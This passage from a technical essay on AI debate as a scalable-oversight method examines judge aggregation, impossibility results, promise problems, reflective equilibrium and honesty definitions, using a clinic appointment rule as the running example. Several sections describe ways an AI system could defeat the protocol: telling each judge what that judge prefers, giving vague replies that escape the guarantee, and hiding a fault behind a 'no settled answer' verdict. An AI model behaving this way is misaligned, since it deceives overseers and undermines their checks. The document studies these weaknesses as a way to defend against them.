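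The number of judgements saved can still differ between judges. If M tolerates three failures among the 32 kinds of patient, reaching 95% confidence takes 23 judgements for a judge who approves of all 32. For a judge who approves of only 30, ρ rises from 8 to 15 and reaching that confidence takes 44 judgements, more than the 29 needed to confirm the verdict directly.

The total number of judgements also grows with the number of judges. In example A, the claim that split into 99 parts at each of three levels took 191 judgements. Seven judges with different standards would need 1,337 in total, compared with 875,000 for seven full checks.

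The debaters also have to predict each judge, and learning to predict one may not help much with another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a simple decision rule to each of several judges in criminal cases. The rules left 2% to 33% of a judge's cases unexplained, so some judges were very consistent. But a model of one judge did much worse at predicting the others, and two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

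The hospital ends up with a verdict from each judge. If all seven accept the rule, their disagreements about single patients didn't change the outcome. If five accept it and two don't, the hospital learns more than it would from a single yes, but it still has to decide whether five is enough.

### Asking what share of people agree

We can replace a disputed leaf with a question about a population: "Would more than half of the people in group P accept this?" The question has a definite answer even if the people in P will never agree with one another.

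In a population question, polling several people measures how opinion is divided. Oversight research usually polls several people to get a more accurate answer. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, for example, asks whether pooling the answers of several raters would improve the training signal. It assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in principle, in which case pooling helps by cancelling errors.

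The cost depends on how evenly people are divided. Suppose a share p of the population accepts the leaf, and we ask m people chosen independently at random. By a bound that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, the chance that the sample gives the wrong majority is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

Setting Hoeffding's bound to 5% gives m = ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²). If 80% of people accept the leaf, 17 answers are enough. If 55% do, 600 are needed. The number of answers is inversely proportional to the square of the margin above 50%, so cutting that margin from 30 points to 5 multiplies the number by about 36. Hoeffding's bound is cautious, and an exact calculation gives 7 and about 270 answers, but the ratio is nearly the same.

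A debate needs more answers than this, because a wrong majority at any leaf can make an honest Alice lose. To keep her chance of losing this way below 5% over 23 runs, the error rate at each leaf has to be about 0.2%.

| Share who accept the leaf | Answers for one leaf at 95% confidence | Answers for a debate with 23 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 805 |
| 70% | 38 | 1,771 |
| 60% | 150 | 7,061 |
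| 55% | 600 | 28,221 |

Nobody knows in advance what share of people are in favour. If the share is 49%, a sample of 17 will show a majority in favour about 47% of the time. Any claim based on 17 answers should therefore be explicitly limited to leaves on which at least 80% of people agree.

Asking AI systems that imitate different kinds of people would be much cheaper than asking real people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave AI judges the age, politics and other attributes of their human participants. After reading the same debates, the AI judges agreed with the people they imitated only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The AI judges were more accurate than the people, but that doesn't help if the aim is to find out what people think.

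Asking more copies of a model adds very little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation r between the errors of AI judges in single-model panels, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 on one benchmark. By a standard formula, m votes with correlation r are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent votes. Even at r = 0.66, 600 votes are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

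### Choosing the population

Suppose the clinic has 30 doctors and 30,000 patients, and 70% of the doctors but only 40% of the patients accept the leaf about missed appointments. If the two groups have equal weight, 55% accept it and the leaf passes. If every person has equal weight, 40% accept it and the leaf fails. Each result is correct for its own weighting of the population. The efficiency theorem applies to both weightings, so it can't help the hospital choose between them.

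With a headcount, a majority might accept a rule that works badly for patients who have trouble travelling, because most patients can travel easily. The hospital could put that leaf only to the patients who have trouble, but they might then reject any rule that doesn't favour them. So choosing the population is partly a decision about whose interests count.

The choice of population belongs in M, and someone should make it before the debate starts, because anyone who chooses after seeing the answers can pick the population that gives the verdict they want. For a public hospital, the obvious candidate to make the choice is the board or health authority that already answers to patients for such rules. An AI developer that hires whichever raters are available online has also chosen a population, perhaps without noticing. Rahman and colleagues deliberately recruited equal numbers of people with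 mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19. This makes sense for comparing the groups, but their overall averages describe that mixture rather than the public.

### Requiring every judge to agree

A more cautious approach is to accept the rule only if every admissible judge accepts it. A judge might count as admissible if they give consistent answers, notice planted faults and have no personal stake in the outcome.

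This adds another AND at the top of the tree, so with 20 judges, an error about any one of them makes Alice's verdict wrong. If each judge approves of all 32 kinds of patient and tolerates three failures, ρ is 20 × 8 = 160 for the whole claim. Debate then takes 478 judgements to reach 95% confidence, compared with 580 to confirm the claim directly, so it saves little.

Requiring unanimity also lets one judge's mistake block a good rule. If each of the 20 judges has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a good rule, the panel will reject about a third of good rules. Adding judges can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. The outcome therefore depends largely on which judges count as "admissible", and people will be tempted to exclude a judge for holding an unpopular view.

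Allowing two dissenters reduces ρ to about 53, because Alice now has to be wrong about three judges. Debate then takes 159 judgements, compared with 522 for a direct check. The saving comes from a looser standard, as it does when the clinic tolerates a few failures. The two dissenters might be the only judges who understand what the rule does to patients with no car.

### Voting on the parts or on the whole

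Whether judges vote on each leaf or on the whole rule can make a large difference, although we have assumed so far that it makes none. Suppose the rule is acceptable only if it treats like cases alike and protects the worst-off patients. Three judges all accept this definition and answer as follows.

| | Treats like cases alike? | Protects the worst off? | Is the rule acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
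| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is perfectly consistent, but the majority accepts both parts and rejects the rule that they define.

The gap can be wider with more leaves. Suppose the rule has ten necessary conditions, and a different tenth of the population rejects each one. Every condition then has 90% support, but nobody accepts the rule. If people's answers to the ten conditions are independent, about 35% accept it.

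List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that replacing majority voting with another method of the same general kind doesn't solve the problem. They consider any method that combines the verdicts of two or more judges on a set of connected claims, such as two separate claims and the claim that both are true. They ask it to meet three conditions:

1. It works for every combination of judges' verdicts, as long as each judge is consistent and has a view on every claim.
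2. It treats all judges equally.
3. The group's verdict on a claim depends only on the judges' verdicts on that claim, in the same way for every claim.

No such method always gives the group a complete and consistent set of verdicts.

The example of the three judges shows why. Under these conditions, the group's verdict on a claim can depend only on how many judges accept it. Exactly two judges accept each of three claims: that the rule treats like cases alike, that it protects the worst off, and that it doesn't do both. If two votes are enough to accept a claim, the group accepts all three, which can't all be true. Otherwise, the group rejects all three and has to accept their opposites, which can't all be true either.

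The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges, because we can keep adding pairs in which one judge accepts both parts and the other rejects both. Each pair raises all three counts by one. With an even number of judges, a tie on one claim is enough, because the group must treat the claim and its opposite the same way.

### What this does to the aggregator

The validity condition requires that correct answers to the parts combine into the correct answer to the whole. Suppose we define the correct answer to every claim as the majority's answer. The correct answers to the two parts are then both yes, which AND combines into yes, but the correct answer to the whole is no. AND therefore violates the validity condition for the majority, even though it satisfies the condition for each judge separately.

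The protocol of Li and colleagues fails here because their proof requires that if Alice's main answer is false, at least one of her answers to the parts is also false. A dishonest Alice can say that the rule is acceptable, answer both parts correctly and win every run. An honest Alice says that the rule is unacceptable, so she must give a false answer to one part to make AND return no. Bob's sampling rule always picks that part, so she loses every run.

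Another aggregator wouldn't help if its only input were the majority's answers to the parts. Those answers would have been the same if all three judges had said yes to both parts, but the majority would then have accepted the rule instead of rejecting it, so no function of those answers can match the majority's verdict on the rule in both cases.

One option is to let the majority decide only the leaves, and define the answer to the whole as whatever the aggregator returns. The validity condition then holds by definition, and the protocol works. In the example, however, the hospital would adopt a rule even though two of its three judges reject it.

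Alternatively, each judge can use their own answers to reach a verdict on the whole rule, and the judges can then vote. The validity condition holds within each judge's tree, and the final vote is another aggregator above them. This approach needs a separate debate or direct check for each judge. It also leaves the group without a coherent explanation for its verdict, since the hospital can't tell whoever wrote the rule which part the majority objected to.

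Requiring unanimity avoids the contradiction when the aggregator is AND, because if every judge accepts every part, every judge accepts the whole. But it gives up completeness. In the example, the judges disagree about each part, so the group has no view on either.

Majority voting on the leaves is also safe if the judges can be lined up so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent. Such an ordering might exist if the doctors differ only in how strict they are. There is none for the three judges above, because they don't all care about the same part of the rule.

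For example C, voting on the whole rule seems better, because patients have to live with the whole rule. It can also take fewer judgements. If at least 80% of people share the same verdict on the rule, 17 people who each judge all 32 kinds of patient make 544 judgements, compared with 805 in the leaf-by-leaf debate. The hospital can still publish the votes on single leaves to show where people disagree, as long as it doesn't combine them into a verdict.

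### The cost of reaching agreement

The judges could also keep talking until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studied how much communication this could take. In his model, N agents, including people and AI systems, discuss M objectives. Each objective is a function that scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the true state, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed when every pair's expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

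For the clinic, the objectives might be total benefit to patients, equal treatment, and protection of the worst off. The agents would try to agree on how well the rule meets each one.

Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. He also gives a method that always reaches agreement, after a number of messages at most proportional to

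M N² D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where D is the largest number of possible states for any objective.

These bounds can be very far apart. With 12 objectives, 20 agents, and ε and δ both 5%, the lower bound is about 20,000 bits, ignoring the unknown constant, while the second term of the upper bound alone is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ messages. For a restricted class of methods, Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound that also grows with D, so the remaining gap there comes mainly from the second term.

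D can be very large too. If a state records which of 30 patients the clinic sees this week, there are 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that the number of messages needn't depend on D when two agents begin with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. In that case, a 2005 result by Aaronson gives about 1/(δε²) messages, which is 1,000 if both tolerances are 10%. But Nayebi considers shared starting beliefs unlikely even between two people.

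All these bounds assume ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also analyses agents who have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. For two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, his bound on the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. However, this is an upper bound for one method that requires the agents to be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners, so it doesn't show that two doctors would need that many steps.

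Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people should agree on a small set of objectives. The lower bound supports this conclusion if the list of values is exponentially long. It gives little reason to worry for a clinic with twelve values, because the oversight required grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

The model also leaves out much of what the two doctors disagree about. Its agents all use the same scoring function for each objective, so they can differ only in their beliefs about the world. The doctors agree about the patients but disagree about what counts as fair treatment. Even if they agreed on the rule's score for every objective, they could still weight the objectives differently and reach opposite verdicts.

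Nayebi's results are most useful as a reason to prefer protocols that don't require everyone to agree, such as a separate verdict for each judge or a vote.

### Experiments on contested claims

Experiments have tested whether debate helps people with opposing views, mostly on questions of fact. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each participant judged a claim, discussed it with AI systems over three rounds, and judged it again. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time.

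| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself raised their accuracy by 6.9 points. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

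Debate helped both groups by about the same amount, which is encouraging. But the groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, despite their different general views, so the experiment doesn't show that debate can bring opposing judges together. Two equally accurate groups can also make mistakes on different claims.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining judges in a larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of single judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Guessing gives 50%, so 57.6% is still modest.

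Majority voting on the judges' separate answers did better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

In panels of copies of one AI model, discussion mainly produced conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%. This is a reason to record people's answers before they talk, especially if the hospital wants to know how many accept the rule.

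These statements all had a correct answer, so voting could improve accuracy by cancelling mistakes. When doctors differ about fairness, it isn't clear that there are any mistakes to cancel. An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), is closer to example C because it used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. It began with 300 of these and kept the 145 on which all four AI debaters gave stable answers. The judge was another AI model, so the results may not carry over to people.

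Before some of the debates, the researchers described to a debater a judge who was likely to disagree with it, then let the debater choose a side. The debaters tended to choose the side that the described judge would favour, rather than the one they had previously supported. This is a problem for claims made separately for each judge, because a system that writes recommendations could learn to give each manager the advice that manager already prefers.

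The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the views they had given earlier, but a separate AI evaluator rated their arguments for the opposite views as better. Carro and colleagues could not measure whether the judge was right, because the questions had no agreed answers. They could still detect a fault in the procedure, because the judge significantly favoured whichever debater spoke second when the debaters took turns. A hospital could check for this fault by repeating a debate about its appointment rule with the speaking order reversed.

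## When there may be no right answer

The doctors who disagree about missed appointments each have a settled view, so either could serve as the judgement oracle. Sometimes a single judge has no settled view. The request may be ambiguous, with a different answer for each meaning. The judge may reach different conclusions depending on where deliberation starts. Or the question may have no right answer, however well anyone deliberates.

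| | B: the next experiment | C: the appointment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Next" could mean this term, when only a survey is possible, or next year, when a laboratory is free | "Acceptable" could mean lawful, or it could mean fair |
| Deliberation depends on its starting point | If the team first asks what could go wrong, it settles on repeating the survey. If it first asks what it most wants to know, it settles on the lab study | A manager who starts from "sickest first" comes to reject penalties for missed appointments. Starting from "waste no slots", she would have come to accept them |
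| No fact to find | One experiment would show how the app affects marks and another how it affects stress, and perhaps nothing makes either result worth more | Perhaps nothing determines how many short delays for patients with sore knees outweigh one long delay for a patient in severe pain |

The AI system can clear up an ambiguous request by asking. The team can find out whether its deliberation depends on the starting point by deliberating again from a different one. But no test shows directly that there is no fact about which answer is right, because people can also keep disagreeing when there is such a fact but it is hard to find.

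### Confining the guarantee to clear cases

Complexity theorists use promise problems to state guarantees that cover only some inputs. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi) introduced them in a study of how hard it is to break codes. *On Promise Problems* (Goldreich, 2005) defines a promise problem as a pair of sets with no member in common, Π_yes and Π_no, whose union is called the promise. An algorithm solves the problem if it answers yes on everything in Π_yes and no on everything in Π_no. On any other input it may give any answer or none.

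For example C, let R be a list of reasonable readings of "acceptable", and let M_r be the reference procedure under reading r. Then

Π_yes = {x : M_r^𝒪(x) = 1 for every r in R}

Π_no = {x : M_r^𝒪(x) = 0 for every r in R}.

A rule that puts patients with suspected cancer last is in Π_no on any sensible list of readings. The rule about missed appointments may be in neither Π_yes nor Π_no. The same definition covers deliberation whose outcome depends on its starting point, if R lists starting points as well as meanings.

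In example B, a promise can exclude borderline scores. The original question is whether an experiment has at least a 30% chance of changing the team's plans. Under the promise, Π_yes contains the experiments with at least a 35% chance, and Π_no contains those with at most a 25% chance. A panel whose estimates are always off by less than five percentage points then answers correctly on every instance inside the promise. Theorists call a problem with this kind of promise a gap problem.

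A promise limits what the guarantee covers, but it doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. Goldreich describes a result by Valiant and Vazirani about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions has a solution. Even if we know that the list has at most one solution, deciding whether it has one is still as hard as the general problem, if we allow randomised reductions. So knowing that a question has a single right answer may not help anyone find it.

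Some leaves of a decomposition tree can also lie outside the promise. In Goldreich's definition, a reduction to a promise problem has to give the right result however the oracle answers queries outside the promise. The same standard makes sense for aggregators. If the clinic tolerates up to three failures among the 32 kinds of patient, and 30 kinds are clearly fine while two are unsettled, the rule passes however those two are judged. If only 28 are clearly fine and four are unsettled, the verdict depends on the unsettled ones, so the whole rule is outside the promise.

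Even harmless unsettled leaves increase the number of judgements a debate needs. If an honest Alice says that all 32 kinds are fine, Bob may draw one of the two unsettled kinds. If judges reject unsettled kinds half the time, she has about a 52% chance of losing at least one of the 23 runs. She can avoid this by conceding both kinds, but the debate then takes more judgements than a direct check.

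### Recognising a clear case

A guarantee of this kind is useful only if somebody can tell whether an instance satisfies the promise. Goldreich points out that textbook problems often begin with a phrase like "given a planar graph", meaning one that can be drawn without crossing lines. A program can test for that quickly. But if the problem begins "given a Hamiltonian graph", meaning one with a round trip that visits every dot once, no fast test is known.

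Exam timetabling shows how large the difference can be. If a program is guaranteed that a set of exams fits into ten time slots, it can decide whether the number of exams is even just by counting them. If it also has to recognise sets that don't fit, it has to solve the timetabling problem. Similarly, checking whether five readings of "acceptable" agree about a rule generally takes more judgement than applying one of them.

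Oversight is also harder because the AI system writes part of the instance. A system that would lose a clear case can make its reply vague enough to fall outside the promise. In example B, it might recommend that the team "strengthen the evidence before expanding", which could be sound advice to add a control group or a poor reason to collect more of the same data. The outcome could then be anything, as AISI says of debates about questions without a perfect answer.

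Counting every unclear instance as a no stops the system from gaining by being vague, but it also changes the problem, since the checker now has to reject unclear replies reliably instead of ignoring them. This approach may suit example C, where the clinic can keep its current rule. But that rule might fail the same test, and keeping it is also a decision about who waits. In example B, the team could end up rejecting every recommendation because none is clearly best.

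### "No settled answer" as a third verdict

A protocol could instead let Alice answer "no settled answer". She would have to name two reasonable readings and show that the reply passes on one and fails on the other. A short argument can establish this because it only claims that two such readings exist, whereas "settled yes" is a claim about every reading in R.

Suppose R has five readings and the clinic again tolerates three failures. Suppose also that whenever Alice says the rule passes on a reading, she says all 32 kinds of patient are fine. The costs at 95% confidence are then as follows.

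| Verdict | What people check | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Settled yes | A debate for each of the five readings, with 23 runs each | 115 |
| Settled no | Four kinds of patient that fail, on each of the five readings | 20 |
| No settled answer | A debate for one reading, and four kinds that fail on another | 27 |

These figures assume that somebody fixed R beforehand. If Alice can add readings to it, she can leave almost any question unsettled, for instance by proposing that "acceptable" means "fits on one page". A person then has to judge whether the new reading is reasonable. This adds only one judgement, but a mistake in it is enough to reverse the verdict, and competent people may disagree about this judgement too.

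A dishonest system could also use the third verdict to conceal a problem, for example by answering "no settled answer" instead of "no" when a hospital's plan has a serious fault. Rewarding that verdict less discourages this, but also gives an honest system a reason to claim more certainty than it has. It seems better to require a full defence of the third verdict and let Bob argue that the supposed failures are not failures.

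A verdict that there is no right answer can be justified and still be wrong. The five readings might disagree only because one of them is mistaken, and a prejudice shared by the people who wrote them could produce agreement.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often recommend deliberating by a method called reflective equilibrium. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, we start from the views we hold, try to systematise them with a few principles, and adjust both until they fit. In example C, the manager might begin with the judgement that nobody in severe pain should wait three months, and the principle that whoever has waited longest goes first. When these conflict, she revises one of them.

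Reflective equilibrium could serve as the reference procedure M if exactly one equilibrium exists and people or computers can reach it. We can check these conditions with two formal models.

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) starts with a set of elements, such as principles and judgements, and divides them into accepted and rejected. A positive constraint joins two elements that fit together and is satisfied if we accept both or reject both. A negative constraint joins two that conflict and is satisfied if we accept exactly one. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one with the greatest total weight W of satisfied constraints.

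A finite set of elements always has a best division, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the dots of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If we turn every line into a negative constraint of equal weight, the most coherent division is the best cut. An exhaustive search over 100 elements would have to check about 10³⁰ divisions.

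Approximations do better than this suggests. One method guarantees at least 87.8% of the greatest possible weight. Thagard and Verbeurgt also used neural networks, which have no such guarantee but settled within 200 cycles in every case they tried, including some with more than 150 propositions. But a guarantee about weight doesn't extend to the verdict, since a division with 90% of the best weight could reject the appointment rule when the best division accepts it.

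A debate about coherence can still go ahead when the best division is hard to find. Alice can propose a division, Bob can propose a better one if he finds it, and a program can add up the weights to compare them. People would only have to judge the constraints.

Uniqueness is a worse problem, because a satisfied constraint of either kind stays satisfied if we swap all the accepted elements with all the rejected ones. Every division therefore ties with the one that accepts exactly what it rejects. We can break the tie by favouring some elements from the outset. Thagard and Verbeurgt favour the results of observation, though they do so to give coherence some connection with truth. They acknowledge that coherence-based judgements are harder to justify in ethics, where it isn't obvious what could play the part of observation.

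### A model with principles and commitments

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, keep principles and judgements apart. A person has a set of commitments C and a theory T, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores each pair by

Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀).

A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S how much the theory implies with few principles, and F how faithful the commitments remain to the initial ones, C₀. The weights α add up to 1. The process alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and the best commitments for the current theory, and it stops when neither changes.

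Existence is easy to prove here. There are finitely many pairs, so one of them has the highest score. Each step either raises the score or changes nothing, so the process can't cycle and must stop.

There can be more than one best pair. One of their examples has two principles and five initial judgements, which we can interpret as a clinic's. The first principle is that appointments should go where they do the most good, and the second is that they should go to whoever has waited longest. Each principle implies three of the judgements, including one that both imply, and contradicts one that the other implies. The first contradicts the judgement that a patient who has waited a year for a knee appointment should be seen before a newcomer whose knee is slightly worse, and the second contradicts the judgement that a patient with suspected cancer should be seen before everyone else.

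A manager who starts with all five judgements ends up with one principle or the other, and the process picks between them at random. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10), both results score 0.992, while keeping all five judgements as separate principles scores 0.82. If we raise the weight on faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.15 and lower the weight on systematicity by the same amount, four pairs tie for the best score, and in each of them the manager keeps a judgement that her principle doesn't imply.

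The process usually reaches a best pair. It did so in 95% of 500 simulations with random initial commitments and in 88% of 500 with random weights. Beisbart and colleagues call a best pair a "full" equilibrium when the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. About 71% of the first set of simulations and 57% of the second ended in a full equilibrium.

These simulations used seven sentences, each of which can be accepted, denied or left open, giving 2,187 possible sets of commitments to compare. A hundred sentences would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested this model and three variants more widely in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, but could draw no general conclusion about how well the models perform because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

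People rarely have all the relevant cases at the start. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who encounter cases one at a time. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a new case, a person can ignore the intuition, set the case aside, change the principle, or apply it less strictly. Two people with the same starting point can choose differently and reach different equilibria. In the model, communities seldom converged on a small number of equilibria, even when their members had much in common. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose assumptions that made agreement easier, so they expect real people to converge no more often.

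Somebody has to choose the weights, the order of the cases and a tie-breaking rule before any of this defines a specific M. M then returns one answer, but a random tie-break shouldn't decide which patients wait. It seems better to let R contain all the equilibria that tie for the best score and accept only what all of them include. In the clinic example, this keeps the judgement that both principles imply and leaves the other four unsettled.

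Debate may also have little human work to save. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, the manager supplies five judgements and three weights, and a computer does the rest. In a more realistic procedure, she would reconsider her judgements at every step, so the number of human judgements would depend on how long the process runs.

### Honesty instead of correctness

For questions without a perfect answer, AISI proposes proving that the AI system is honest rather than that it is correct. Honesty is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A debate aimed at honesty could return the system's "genuine best guess" even when certainty is impossible. AISI also hopes that this weaker aim would take less computing and would not require arguments to be as stable.

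AISI's draft definition of honesty is based on many runs of M(x), some correct and some incorrect. The system is honest if no small circuit can distinguish the correct runs from the incorrect ones more than slightly better than chance. Roughly speaking, the circuits are allowed to use the AI system's own abilities. If a circuit could pick out the incorrect runs, the system could have used that circuit to improve its answer.

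Suppose a system forecasts the results of 1,000 experiments and gets 700 right. If a quick test, such as checking whether the forecast relies on one small study, flags 40% of the wrong forecasts and only 10% of the right ones, the system wasn't giving its best guess. If every quick test flags right and wrong forecasts at about the same rate, the errors come from things the system couldn't efficiently work out.

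This suits forecasts, because later events show which ones were right. It doesn't yet help when no fact settles the answer, because the definition still divides runs into correct and incorrect. If no run about the appointment rule is correct or incorrect, a circuit has nothing to distinguish, so every system passes, including one that tosses a coin. AISI describes the definition as an initial guess and asks for better ones.

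We could instead test whether the system's answers are consistent, by checking whether it gives the same verdict on the rule when a different manager asks, or when we describe the same delay as a loss for some patients rather than a gain for others. These tests don't require a right answer. They would catch the system that gives each manager the advice that manager prefers, but not one that consistently pursues a hidden aim.

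UK AISI has also sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy) in which training by debate is meant to make an AI research agent honest. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so it doesn't use the weaker aim. It also limits the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements. An accompanying advisory system may help prioritise research, which is close to example B. Example C is outside the sketch.

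### Can efficiency be stated without truth?

If a protocol uses 191 human judgements, we can count them whether or not the claim under debate has a right answer. But a protocol that tosses a coin uses none, so efficiency is not enough by itself. We also need to know whether the protocol is complete, meaning that it accepts what it should accept, and sound, meaning that it rejects what it should reject. Both properties require a standard for what it should accept or reject.

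The best argument that a task doesn't need a true answer is that the target can be a procedure. Suppose the hospital publishes five readings of "acceptable", names its judges and specifies how they vote. It is then a factual question whether a protocol agrees with that procedure 95% of the time, even if there are no moral facts. The efficiency theorems would still apply, however arbitrary the judges' answers were. Institutions already work this way. An appeal court can check whether a lower court followed sentencing law without assuming that one exact sentence, such as 14 months, was the true one.

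The strongest argument on the other side is that anyone can show an impressive reduction in human judgements by choosing an M that requires a lot of them. A protocol that takes 191 judgements needs far fewer than a full check that takes 125,000, but 191 times as many as having one doctor read the claim once. If there is a right answer, we can say that the full check is more likely to find it than the doctor is, so approximating the check is worth more than copying the doctor. Without a right answer, we need some other reason to care what the full check would have concluded, and the efficiency theorem doesn't provide one.

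Theorists who use these results for safety rely on such a reason. For Irving, the reason is the assumption that M is safe, and in the UK AISI sketch it is the hypothesis that M gives correct answers. If M is not safe, a copy that uses fewer resources won't be safe either.

A longer procedure may be preferable for reasons that don't depend on its verdict being true. It may include the views of patients whom a single doctor would overlook, or a different panel using it may reach the same result. People can check whether a procedure has these properties. The properties justify some extra effort, but don't determine how much, and a procedure can have both and still treat people badly.

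The argument for yes therefore holds for the efficiency claim itself, as long as whoever makes the claim specifies the procedure and what it guarantees. But the argument for no shows that the saving is not evidence of good oversight. Safety may be an easier target than correctness here, because people can agree that some outcomes are harmful without agreeing on which rule is best. Even if nothing determines how to rank a dozen sensible appointment rules, a rule that makes patients with suspected cancer wait until it is too late to treat them is unsafe under any interpretation. A hospital can test its judges and its protocol on rules like that.
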